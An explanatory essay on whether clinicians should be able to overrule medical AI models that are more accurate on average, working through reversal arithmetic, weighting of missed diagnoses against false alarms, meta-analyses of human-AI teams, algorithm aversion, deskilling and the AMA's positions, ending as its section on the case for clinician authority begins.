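# When clinicians overrule a more accurate model: effects on decision quality and malpractice liability

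## What a reversal is and when it lowers accuracy

Hospitals use software to read scans, estimate risks and suggest diagnoses, but a clinician usually reviews the software's recommendation and makes the final decision. Clinicians will sometimes correct a mistaken recommendation and sometimes reject an accurate one. Whether patients benefit from this arrangement depends on how often each happens and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

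A 45-year-old man in Moscow had a CT scan of his head after a fall. A model flagged a small bleed between the skull and the brain's outer covering. The radiologist's report did not mention a bleed, but two experts who reviewed the scan for a study found it. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) reports twelve scans in which the model flagged a real bleed that the radiologist's report missed, out of a sample of 3,409 from the city's hospitals. In 293 other scans, the model flagged a bleed that did not exist.

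The two kinds of case look much alike to the radiologist, who sees a flag on the screen but no bleed. Changes left by old surgery can produce either kind. They are a leading cause of false alarms in bleed-detection software, but Khoruzhaya and colleagues attributed two of the twelve missed bleeds to such changes, which had hidden real blood from the radiologist. Other conditions can also look like blood. *Rogue AI*, a set of cases from 2024, includes a brain starved of oxygen, in which the fluid spaces at the base of the brain look abnormally dense, much as they do when they fill with blood.

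A reversal is a clinician's decision to replace a model's recommendation with a different one. Much of the literature calls this an "override". For example, a radiologist can dismiss a bleed that the model flagged or report one that it did not. "Model" here means any software that turns facts about a patient into a recommendation, from an image classifier to a system built on a large language model.

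Judging reversals requires three accuracy figures for the same patients. Model-alone accuracy is the share of cases that would be right if clinicians followed every recommendation. Clinician-alone accuracy is the share that clinicians get right without seeing the model's output. Assisted accuracy is the share they get right after seeing the output and making the final decision themselves. The clinicians' figures are normally means over many people, and "average provider" refers to the mean performance of the clinicians who would otherwise decide. Some individual clinicians are more accurate than a model that outperforms the average provider. In the radiology experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the other 22% did at least as well without it.

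### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

A hospital deciding whether to buy a model will compare assisted accuracy with clinician-alone accuracy. To decide whether clinicians should be free to reverse the model, it has to compare assisted accuracy with model-alone accuracy, because clinicians using a model can be much more accurate than unaided clinicians and still less accurate than the model alone.

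*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, a result called "human augmentation." It did not find "human-AI synergy," which means that people with AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone.

Their much larger follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), shows the same pattern. Across 1,955 measured effects, people with AI outscored people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those effects, fewer than one in ten, also included a score for the AI working alone, which is needed to assess reversals. In these, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the human alone and the AI alone. This benchmark is slightly unfair to teams, because picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact tends to select one that is too high. The figures also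 cover all sorts of tasks, not just medicine, and the results vary enormously between experiments.

Reviews confined to medicine agree, within the limits of their evidence. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 studies from clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the combination rarely reaches its full potential. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined studies with a model-only arm and found that clinicians using the language model did not consistently outperform it alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

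A randomised trial with 70 American doctors shows what this looks like up close. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave them written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors with ordinary reference material scored 75%. Doctors who saw the model's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. The model alone averaged 87%. So the software plainly helped the doctors, by seven to ten points, and there is no sign that the doctors helped the software. The gap between the assisted doctors and the model was small enough to be chance, though, so the trial does not show that they held it back either. (The percentages are marks against a grading scheme, not shares of patients diagnosed correctly.)

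*Decision-aid or Controller* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment on choosing antidepressants. Clinicians were no more accurate with the model's recommendations than without them, and in both cases they did significantly worse than the model alone.

### The reversal formula

Suppose clinicians see every recommendation and reverse some of them. Where they leave the recommendation standing, the final decision is the model's own. The whole difference between assisted accuracy and model-alone accuracy therefore comes from the reversed cases:

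*change in accuracy = share of cases reversed × (chance that the clinician's answer is right in those cases − chance that the model's answer was right in them)*

This is bookkeeping. It holds whatever the clinician's reasons were, and it needs no assumption about who is cleverer.

If a clinician changes the model's answer in a yes/no decision, say from "bleed" to "no bleed", exactly one of the two answers is right, so the two chances in the bracket add up to one. Reversals therefore raise accuracy if the model was wrong in more than half of the reversed cases, and lower it if the model was wrong in fewer than half.

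In the Moscow data, radiologists and models disagreed on 354 of the 3,409 scans (10.4%). In 305 of these, the model had flagged a bleed and the radiologist reported none; 12 were real bleeds and 293 were false alarms. In the other 49, the radiologist reported a bleed that the model had not flagged, and was right in 45. The radiologists were therefore right in 338 disagreements (95.5%) and the models in 16 (4.5%). Applying the formula, 10.4% multiplied by the difference of 91 points gives a gain of about 9.4 points, which matches the difference between the model-alone accuracy of 90.1% and the assisted accuracy of 99.5% that Khoruzhaya and colleagues report. Reversals raised accuracy this much because the models were much less accurate than the radiologists.

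Two features of the study make that gain less certain. The expert readers who decided the correct answer could see both the radiologist's report and the model's output, and a colleague's report may well have influenced them. Radiologists could also ignore the software. A radiologist who never opened the model's output did not strictly reverse it, and nobody recorded how often that happened.

When there are more than two possible answers, the clinician and the model can disagree and both be wrong. Reversals can therefore lower accuracy even when the model was wrong in most of the reversed cases. For example, if the model named the wrong disease in 60% of those cases and the clinicians named the right one in only 30%, the reversals lowered accuracy in those cases from 40% to 30%.

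### A thousand patients

Now suppose the model is more accurate than the clinicians. For 1,000 patients who each need a yes/no decision, the model is right in 900 cases, and clinicians working alone are right in 800.

The effect of reversals also depends on whether the model and the clinician err on the same patients. Suppose first that their errors are independent, so that a case the model gets wrong is no harder than usual for the clinician. Of the 1,000 cases, both are right in 720 (90% of 80%), only the model in 180, only the clinician in 80, and neither in 20. They disagree in 260 cases, and the model is right in 180 of those, or 69%.

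If clinicians keep their own answer whenever they disagree with the model, they reverse all 260 recommendations, losing 180 right answers and gaining 80. The total falls from the model's 900 to 800, which is what clinicians would have scored without the model. If they reverse a random half of those recommendations, they lose 90 right answers and gain 40, for a total of 850. That is 50 more than unaided clinicians get right, so researchers would count this as a success if their study had no model-alone arm.

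Clinicians do better when they reverse the model selectively. If they reverse only 60 recommendations, 40 of which were model errors, they gain 40 correct decisions and lose 20. The total rises to 920, which is higher than either the clinicians or the model would reach alone. If they reversed only the 80 errors that a clinician can correct, the total would reach 980.

Next let the errors overlap, as they will if the same faint or ambiguous scans defeat both. The averages stay at 900 and 800.

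| Cases out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the model right | 180 | 120 |
| Only the clinician right | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Disagreements | 260 | 140 |
| Model right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |
| Total with perfect selection | 980 | 920 |

With overlapping errors, perfect selection gains only 20 cases and is much harder to approach. The 60 well-chosen reversals came from clinicians who reversed half of the correctable model errors (40 of 80) and a ninth of the right answers they disagreed with (20 of 180). If clinicians reverse at the same rates when the errors overlap, they fix 10 errors and spoil about 13 right answers, so the number of correct answers falls to 897. The clinicians are as discerning as before, but their reversals are now slightly harmful because there are fewer errors they can fix and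 more right answers they might spoil for each of those errors.

To avoid lowering accuracy, clinicians must be more likely to reverse a wrong recommendation than a right one, by at least the ratio of cases where only the model is right to cases where only the clinician is right. If the model's and clinicians' errors are independent, that ratio is 180 to 80, so clinicians must be at least 2.25 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation. If the errors overlap, the ratio is 120 to 20, so they must be at least six times as likely.

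It is hard to establish how often clinicians and models make the same errors in practice. In the Moscow sample, the model and the radiologist never missed the same bleed, which Khoruzhaya and colleagues treat as a key finding. Radiologists missed 12 of the 1,101 bleeds and models missed 45, so if the errors were independent, one would expect only about 0.5 shared misses. The result is therefore weak evidence, since chance could explain it, and the study's confidence interval allows for overlap in up to a quarter of the radiologists' misses. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports that adding one product's detections to a first reader's would have raised the share of bleeds found from 86.4% to 96.0%, but calls this a theoretical upper bound because it assumes ideal use and does not account for correlated errors.

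In both columns of the table, the model leads the clinician by 100 cases, and the whole lead comes from cases where they disagree (180 minus 80, or 120 minus 20). A model can be more accurate than a clinician only by sometimes disagreeing with that clinician. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*. They argue that the better the model, the more of its value lies in cases where the physician already believes something else, and that physicians do not know what to do with output that conflicts with their beliefs.

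### When reversals do harm

Reversals lower average accuracy when the model is more accurate than the average clinician on the patients in question, clinicians are poor at spotting which recommendations are wrong, and they have little contextual information. Contextual information means facts about the patient that the clinician has and the model does not use.

A model's published accuracy comes from particular patients and scanners, and it may not hold for the patients in question. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite earlier work from the same Moscow programme in which the accuracy of models for chest X-rays and brain CT dropped significantly when testing moved from archived scans to live practice. If the model in the example were right in 750 cases at its new hospital instead of 900, and its errors were independent of the clinicians' errors, the clinicians would be right in 200 of the 350 disagreements.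 Even a crude rule of always keeping their own answer would then produce 50 more correct answers than always following the model. Experiments in other fields are consistent with this. According to a summary by epocrates, a publisher of clinical reference tools, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that collaboration improved results when the humans outperformed the model.

Spotting the model's errors is a separate skill from making accurate diagnoses. A clinician could be mediocre at reading scans but very good at noticing that the model has mistaken a surgical scar for blood. Clinicians may also be able to learn this skill. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and attributes its discouraging result to experiments designed with too little attention to human learning. If that is right, the average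 experiment understates how well a clinician might perform after a year with the same model.

Contextual information can let the clinician be right when the model is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the notes record a persistent cough, pneumonia is the likely explanation. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. A model that uses only the image gives both patients the same answer, however good it is at reading images. Contextual information therefore adds to the cases that only the clinician gets right, and it also helps the clinician judge which recommendations to doubt. This advantage depends on the model not using the notes, so it can change if a developer adds them to the model's input.

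All three conditions can hold for some patients in a hospital and fail for others. Delegation accounts for this with a rule, set in advance, that assigns each case to the model alone, the clinician alone, or the clinician with the model.

### Misses and false alarms

The discussion so far treats all mistakes as equal, but patients would not. A missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm usually takes some of a specialist's time and perhaps another scan.

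Suppose a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and let *p* be the chance that a patient has the disease. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 10*p* for answering "no" and 1 − *p* for answering "yes". "Yes" is the better answer when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Agarwal and colleagues state the general rule that "yes" is better when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative.

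If a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, changing the model's "no" to a "yes" helps patients on average once the chance of disease exceeds 1/11, even though at that level the change is wrong ten times out of eleven. For example, if clinicians make 110 such changes and 15 of the patients are ill, they prevent 15 misses, which would have done as much harm as 150 false alarms, and cause 95 false alarms. They make 80 fewer correct decisions than the model would have, but patients are better off overall. Changing the model's "yes" to a "no" helps on average only if the chance of disease is below 1/11, so the clinician needs to be right more than ten times out of eleven.

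The ranking of clinician and model can flip for the same reason. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared a model with routine radiology reports on 495 scans. The model missed 8 patients with bleeds and raised 46 false alarms. The reports missed 16 and raised 11. The reports were therefore more accurate, with 27 mistakes against 54. But if a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the model does better, with a weighted total of 126 against 171 for the reports. The two score equally when a miss counts as much as a little over four false alarms.

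In the Moscow scans, 12 of the 305 flags that the radiologists did not follow were real bleeds. That is 3.9%, well under the 1/11 threshold, so the reversals were worth making as a group if missing a bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm. But the reversals avoided 293 false alarms and missed 12 bleeds, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Anyone who thinks that missing a bleed is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm should have preferred the radiologists to follow all 305 flags, even though their accuracy in the study was 99.5%. Several of the missed bleeds were small or old, so a ratio that high may be too severe for them, but it may be reasonable for a fresh bleed in a man who has just fallen.

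### Why harm needs a mistake in weighing

Seeing the model's output cannot, on average, worsen the decisions of a clinician who weighs all the evidence correctly. Such a clinician can always decide as they would have without the output, and they change their answer only when the new evidence makes another answer better. They also do at least as well, on average, as the model alone, because they have the option of following every recommendation and depart from one only when they expect to do better.

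Consider 1,000 patients whose scans look almost clear to a clinician, who puts the chance of a bleed at 5%. If that estimate is accurate, 50 of them have one. When a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, "yes" is the correct answer only if the chance of a bleed is above about 9%. An unaided clinician therefore answers "no" for all 1,000 and misses 50 bleeds, equivalent to 500 false alarms. Now suppose a model flags 90% of the patients with bleeds and 20% of those without, or 45 of the 50 and 190 of the 950. Flagged patients have a 19% chance of a bleed (45 in 235), so the correct response to a flag is "yes". This results in 190 false alarms and five misses, equivalent to 240 false alarms. If the model were so poor that flagged patients had only an 8% chance of a bleed, the correct answer would still be "no" for everyone, and the total would stay at 500.

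Agarwal and colleagues set out the ways this can go wrong in one equation, adapted from the economist David Grether's work on how people revise their beliefs:

*log odds after seeing the output = b × log(likelihood ratio of the output) + d × log odds from the clinician's own reading*

The likelihood ratio of a model's output is how many times more common that output is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. In the example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 20, or 4.5. A clinician who weighs the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. Giving the model's output too much weight is called automation bias (*b* greater than *d*), and giving it too little is called automation neglect (*b* less than *d*).

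Automation neglect is the milder fault by at least one measure. If clinicians give their own reading its proper weight but the model too little, their beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough. Any change they make to their answer is then correct, so they never do worse than they would without the model. They can still do much worse than the model alone. For example, a clinician who gives the model's flag a quarter of its proper weight raises their estimate of the chance of a bleed from 5% to about 7%, which is still below the threshold, so they answer "no" for every patient. The resulting loss is 500, compared with 240 from following the model.

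One possible source of such neglect is algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm is known to be more accurate. According to epocrates, it appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts.

Automation bias can make clinicians less accurate than if they had never seen the model's output, because they can give a moderate flag too much weight and change a decision they should have kept.

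Signal dependence neglect can do the same damage, and it is an easier mistake to make. It means treating one's own reading and the model's as independent evidence when both rest partly on the same data. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the model's published rates of flagging 90% of patients with bleeds and 20% of those without might hold only for patients in general. Among patients whose scans look almost clear to the clinician, the model does worse because it works from the same image. If it flags 60% of those with bleeds and 40% of those without, it produces 30 true flags and 380 false ones. The chance of a bleed after a flag is then only 7%, and the right answer is still "no". A clinician who has read the validation study and multiplied correctly, but counted the same image twice, believes the chance is 19% and answers "yes" to all 410. The result is 380 false alarms and 20 misses.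 With each miss counted as ten false alarms, that totals 580, against 500 with no model.

All of this concerns averages. In single cases, a clinician who weighs everything perfectly will sometimes abandon a right answer because of the model's output. In the trial of Everett and colleagues, doctors answered first and then consulted the model. Their marks for final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%. The falls in 8% of cases do not by themselves show that the doctors weighed the model's output badly, though a fall in the average mark would have.

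The argument also depends on the assumption that clinicians weigh mistakes as their patients would. Agarwal and colleagues' equations weight a miss and a false alarm by how bad each is for the decision-maker, which for a doctor includes the chance of a lawsuit. A doctor who expects to be sued for one kind of mistake but not the other can reason correctly and still reverse recommendations that the patient would want left alone. The risk of being sued depends partly on the standard of care, which is the level of care that negligence law requires of a clinician. Courts base that standard on professional custom or on what a reasonable clinician would do.

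## The case for letting the better model's answer stand

A hospital could prevent every harmful reversal by forbidding clinicians to overrule the model. Supporters accept that the model will sometimes be wrong, but they think clinicians who try to correct its errors will introduce more than they fix. Psychologists began making this argument about simple formulas in the 1950s, and four authors made it about large language models in August 2026.

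### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, compared two ways of turning the facts collected about a person into a prediction. A clinician can weigh the facts in their head, or a clerk can put them into a formula or look them up in a table of past outcomes. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would complete a training course or break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula predicted at least as well as the clinician.

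Meehl returned to the subject with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by which time nearly a hundred such comparisons had produced much the same result. One reason they gave is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician who is tired or has just seen a striking case may not. Another is that clinicians seldom find out how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to learn which facts matter.

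Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded from 136 studies that the formula almost always equals or beats the clinician. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse in studies where the evidence included a face-to-face interview.

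In roughly half of the studies, neither clinicians nor formulas were clearly more accurate. When the two tie, using the formula may cost less, but it does not make decisions more accurate. The studies compared clinicians with formulas, so they give little direct evidence about clinicians who see a formula's answer and can overrule it.

### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which nobody should follow the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out. Such facts occur too rarely to noticeably affect the data behind the formula, but their implications are obvious to anyone who knows of them.

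By contrast, a clinician's impression that a patient is unusually determined to recover may correctly suggest a better outcome but doesn't guarantee it, and the formula may already capture part of that impression through other facts. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, so their harmful changes outnumber their helpful ones. They thought clinicians might do better than the formula if they overruled it less often, but added that nobody had studied this adequately.

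A clinician can lower accuracy in this way even while catching every real exception. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes/no predictions. Ten involve a true broken leg, and the formula gets all ten wrong. It is right in 90% of the other 990. A clinician who reverses the ten gains ten right answers. But if the clinician also sees a broken leg in 50 of the ordinary cases and reverses those, they spoil about 45 right answers and fix about five, so the total falls by 30. The clinician would break even at only 12 or 13 false exceptions, little more than one for each real one.

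A language model that reads the full notes should miss fewer rare, decisive facts, such as a broken leg, than a formula built on five test scores, but it will still miss any that nobody has written down.

### The argument in *JAMA*

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*), applies the argument to language models. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, an online primary care company; and his father, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist with investments in Curai and OpenAI. The Khoslas therefore stand to gain if hospitals accept the essay's conclusion. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Neal Khosla described Curai's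 mission as proving that AI could outperform humans at "the core cognitive work of medicine".

The four disagree with the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, which want AI to support physicians, not replace their decisions. They also reject the physician Robert Wachter's forecast that the best care will come from doctors using AI and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Their claim covers only cognitive work. They accept that surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy will still need people, because current robots cannot do them alone.

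They begin with five tasks at which, they argue, language models already match or beat physicians: drawing out relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes some of the evidence they cite:

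- In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's conversational system AMIE favourably for eliciting complaints 97% of the time, against 50% for human doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
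- In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days. Patients whose doctors adjusted it took more than 56.

Only the insulin trial involved treating real patients, and a program that can change a dose between appointments might be faster without having better judgement. In all four comparisons, the doctors worked without the model. These comparisons support the premise that models can be more accurate than the average provider, but they don't show what happens when a doctor checks the model.

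The essay also argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is better than the two together, and that people who step in to correct its errors are likely to make results worse. Emanuel explained the reasoning to Southwick: if a model is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own, and the better it gets, the more of their corrections will be mistakes. In 1,000 cases, such a model makes one error. A doctor who catches it but also reverses ten of the 999 right answers leaves ten errors instead of one. This assumes that as the model improves, doctors keep overruling it about as often. If they learned that it was almost never wrong, they might almost never overrule it, and the loss would then be tiny.

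The authors also expect algorithm aversion and the loss of skill from relying on software to widen the gap between the model and the clinicians who check it. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone on patients. They note that a few studies since 2024 found physicians equal to AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and in cases with atypical features, and that models remain unpredictable when testers try to trip them up. Physicians' organizations were unpersuaded. The American Medical Association's chief executive insisted to Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that doctors "have to be in the loop". Ranji, in *Insights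 from Sumant Ranji, MD*, also urged caution, citing medicine's long experience with quality improvement.

### Does a person make a better model worse?

The essay's main evidence that checking does harm is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They searched 5,126 papers and included 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision.

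Each effect size is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores so that results from very different tasks can be compared. On average, the human and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 below. The combination scored 0.54 standard deviations lower than the AI alone where the AI was better, but 0.46 higher than the person alone where the person was better.

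One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy. With the AI they reached 69%, a large gain but still below the AI's own accuracy. People alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

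If that explanation is right, the split is a warning about people who can barely do the task themselves. Someone who is 55% accurate at spotting fake reviews does little better than chance. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time when the model is right 90% of the time is also less accurate than the model, but has far more to go on when deciding whether to trust it. The meta-analysis found losses across experiments in which the AI outperformed the people, but it did not follow one group of experts as their model improved, which is the situation the *JAMA* paper predicts.

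The experiments are also old for this field. They were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few could have involved the kind of language model that the essay is about. Many participants were students or people hired online for small tasks, and by the essay's count at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether the type of participant mattered and found no significant difference, which somewhat weakens this objection. But results varied enormously between experiments, for reasons the analysis could only partly explain, and that variation could easily hide a real difference for doctors.

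Vaccaro and colleagues compared each team with the human alone or the model alone, whichever had done better in that experiment. A hospital has to choose before it knows which will do better. If it has tested the model on its own patients and found it clearly more accurate than its clinicians, the model alone is the right comparison. Without such a test, the hospital can't yet act on the advice to follow the better one. Picking the winner after the fact also biases the comparison slightly against teams, as it did in *AutoAnalysis*, so the loss of 0.54 is probably somewhat too large and the gain of 0.46 somewhat too small.

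The loss remains despite all this, and *AutoAnalysis* found one too. But Vaccaro and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than the essay does. They want researchers to look for better ways to divide the work between people and AI, and they do not think combining the two is a bad idea. They add that including a person who prevents rare and very harmful errors may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy somewhat.

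### Evidence from medicine

The *JAMA* essay also cites the 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues. As Medical Economics quotes it, the review found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone, or the better of the two. This finding is weaker than the essay's argument requires. A team that fails to beat the model may still match it, in which case reversals do no harm on average and the objection to them is that they take up clinicians' time. Steyvers and Kumar ask in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) why people should be involved at all, law and ethics aside, if they could do better by always following the AI.

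*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes the same review slightly differently. It reports that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected, which implies that some did. It also reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one deferred to the other. A broader scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from teaming, usually on short-term measures of a single task. If those benefits are relative to an unaided clinician, they are compatible with everything the essay claims.

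Newer experiments that include all three arms allow a more direct test. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists three such experiments.

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning: 6 written cases, 50 physicians (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and management decisions: 5 written cases, 92 physicians (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
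| Right diagnosis in a list of ten: 302 published cases, 20 physicians (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The model alone scored highest every time, as it did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. These figures show no sign that doctors added anything to the model. It is harder to determine how much they lowered its score, because the shortfall ranges from less than one point to 16. The largest gap also comes from a trial in which doctors could use a chatbot as they liked, so a doctor who never asked it the right question had no recommendation to overrule.

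All three experiments used models from 2023, either GPT-4 or a version of Google's PaLM 2. Later comparisons in the same list mostly strengthen the claim that models are more accurate than physicians. For example, OpenAI's o1, working from text alone, gave an exact or near diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 real emergency cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. That study didn't test physicians using the model, so it cannot show whether overruling a model becomes more harmful as models improve.

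UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study that seems at first to directly refute the case for letting the better model's answer stand. Researchers took over 2,000 written cases with 40,000 diagnoses from physicians and had five language models diagnose the same cases. They then simulated different kinds of groups, and those that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than groups of either alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to the different errors that people and models make. Physicians' opinions can therefore contain useful information that even several good models lack.

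But no physician in those simulated groups had the final say. The researchers combined the opinions by a fixed method, as Meehl recommended for test scores and interview notes. This finding supports adding the clinician's opinion to the calculation, but it doesn't support letting the clinician overrule the output.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), suggest one reason clinicians might overrule a more accurate model. Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. A radiologist who has seen software mistake a surgical scar for blood might likewise discount its later flags.

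*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite tendency among lay people, who gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight and were less accurate as a result, which fits the essay's claim that aversion is strongest among experts.

Clinicians can also trust a model too much, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that too much trust and too little are both common. A clinician who defers too readily will accept nearly all of the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and will be about as accurate as the model. Clinicians can do much worse than a better model only if they reject many of its right answers, so the essay's prediction depends on aversion outweighing deference.

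### Loss of skill

If clinicians lose skill by relying on software, the model's lead over them will grow even if the model stays the same. The essay's example is colonoscopy, in which software highlights possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Polish study behind this claim, which followed 19 endoscopists through 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. They found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations done before their clinics adopted the software and 22.4% of those done after. Sánchez treats this drop as a signal that needs confirming, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from other changes over the same period.

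A Norwegian trial did not confirm that using AI erodes endoscopists' skills. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists work without AI software, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, their performance after removal was no better or worse than before they used the software. The six experienced doctors' results barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% across the three periods.

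The Norwegian trial was large enough to make a fall as big as the Polish one unlikely. Such a fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, and the lower limits of the trial's confidence intervals are all 0.76 or higher. The trial could still have missed a more limited loss of skill. Its measure ignores polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, many of the extra adenomas found with the software were 5 mm or smaller. Several of the less experienced doctors also did few examinations in the final phase, one of them only 14. Training with the software may even improve beginners' skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six endoscopists and reported better later results among those who had trained with it.

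The essay also compares medicine with chess, where human–computer teams once beat computers playing alone but no longer did by 2017. In chess, however, the human and the computer can both see the whole board, so the human can't notice a relevant fact that the computer lacks.

Even if doctors do lose skill, it is not obvious that their reversals become more harmful. They might be worse at judging the model's answers, or they might defer to it more and reverse its answers less often. Loss of skill is also a problem for the policy of letting every answer stand, since doctors would then get no practice at the task. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI when a power cut or a cyberattack takes the computers down.

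## The case for keeping the clinician's power to reverse

Clinicians might deserve the last word even over a model that is more accurate on average. It may do worse than they do at their own hospital or with some of their patients, and most of the evidence that it is better comes from written or simulated cases. Patients also need more from a clinician than a correct answer. Finally, a disagreement between clinician and model can show that a case needs a closer look. Supporters of following the model have answers to all of these arguments, some better than others.

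### Who holds this view

At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". In August, the AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) made physicians responsible for weighing evidence and risks and for reaching decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. The AMA accepts in the framework that physicians will give up some of their current tasks. The framework relies on trust and accountability, and includes no data on whether physicians improve a model's answers.

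In nonbinding guidance released in October, the AMA took a more flexible position on AI that performs clinical functions itself. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the guidance says "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and that oversight can change as the evidence does. Under that principle, a model with good enough results could be allowed to act without a physician's approval.

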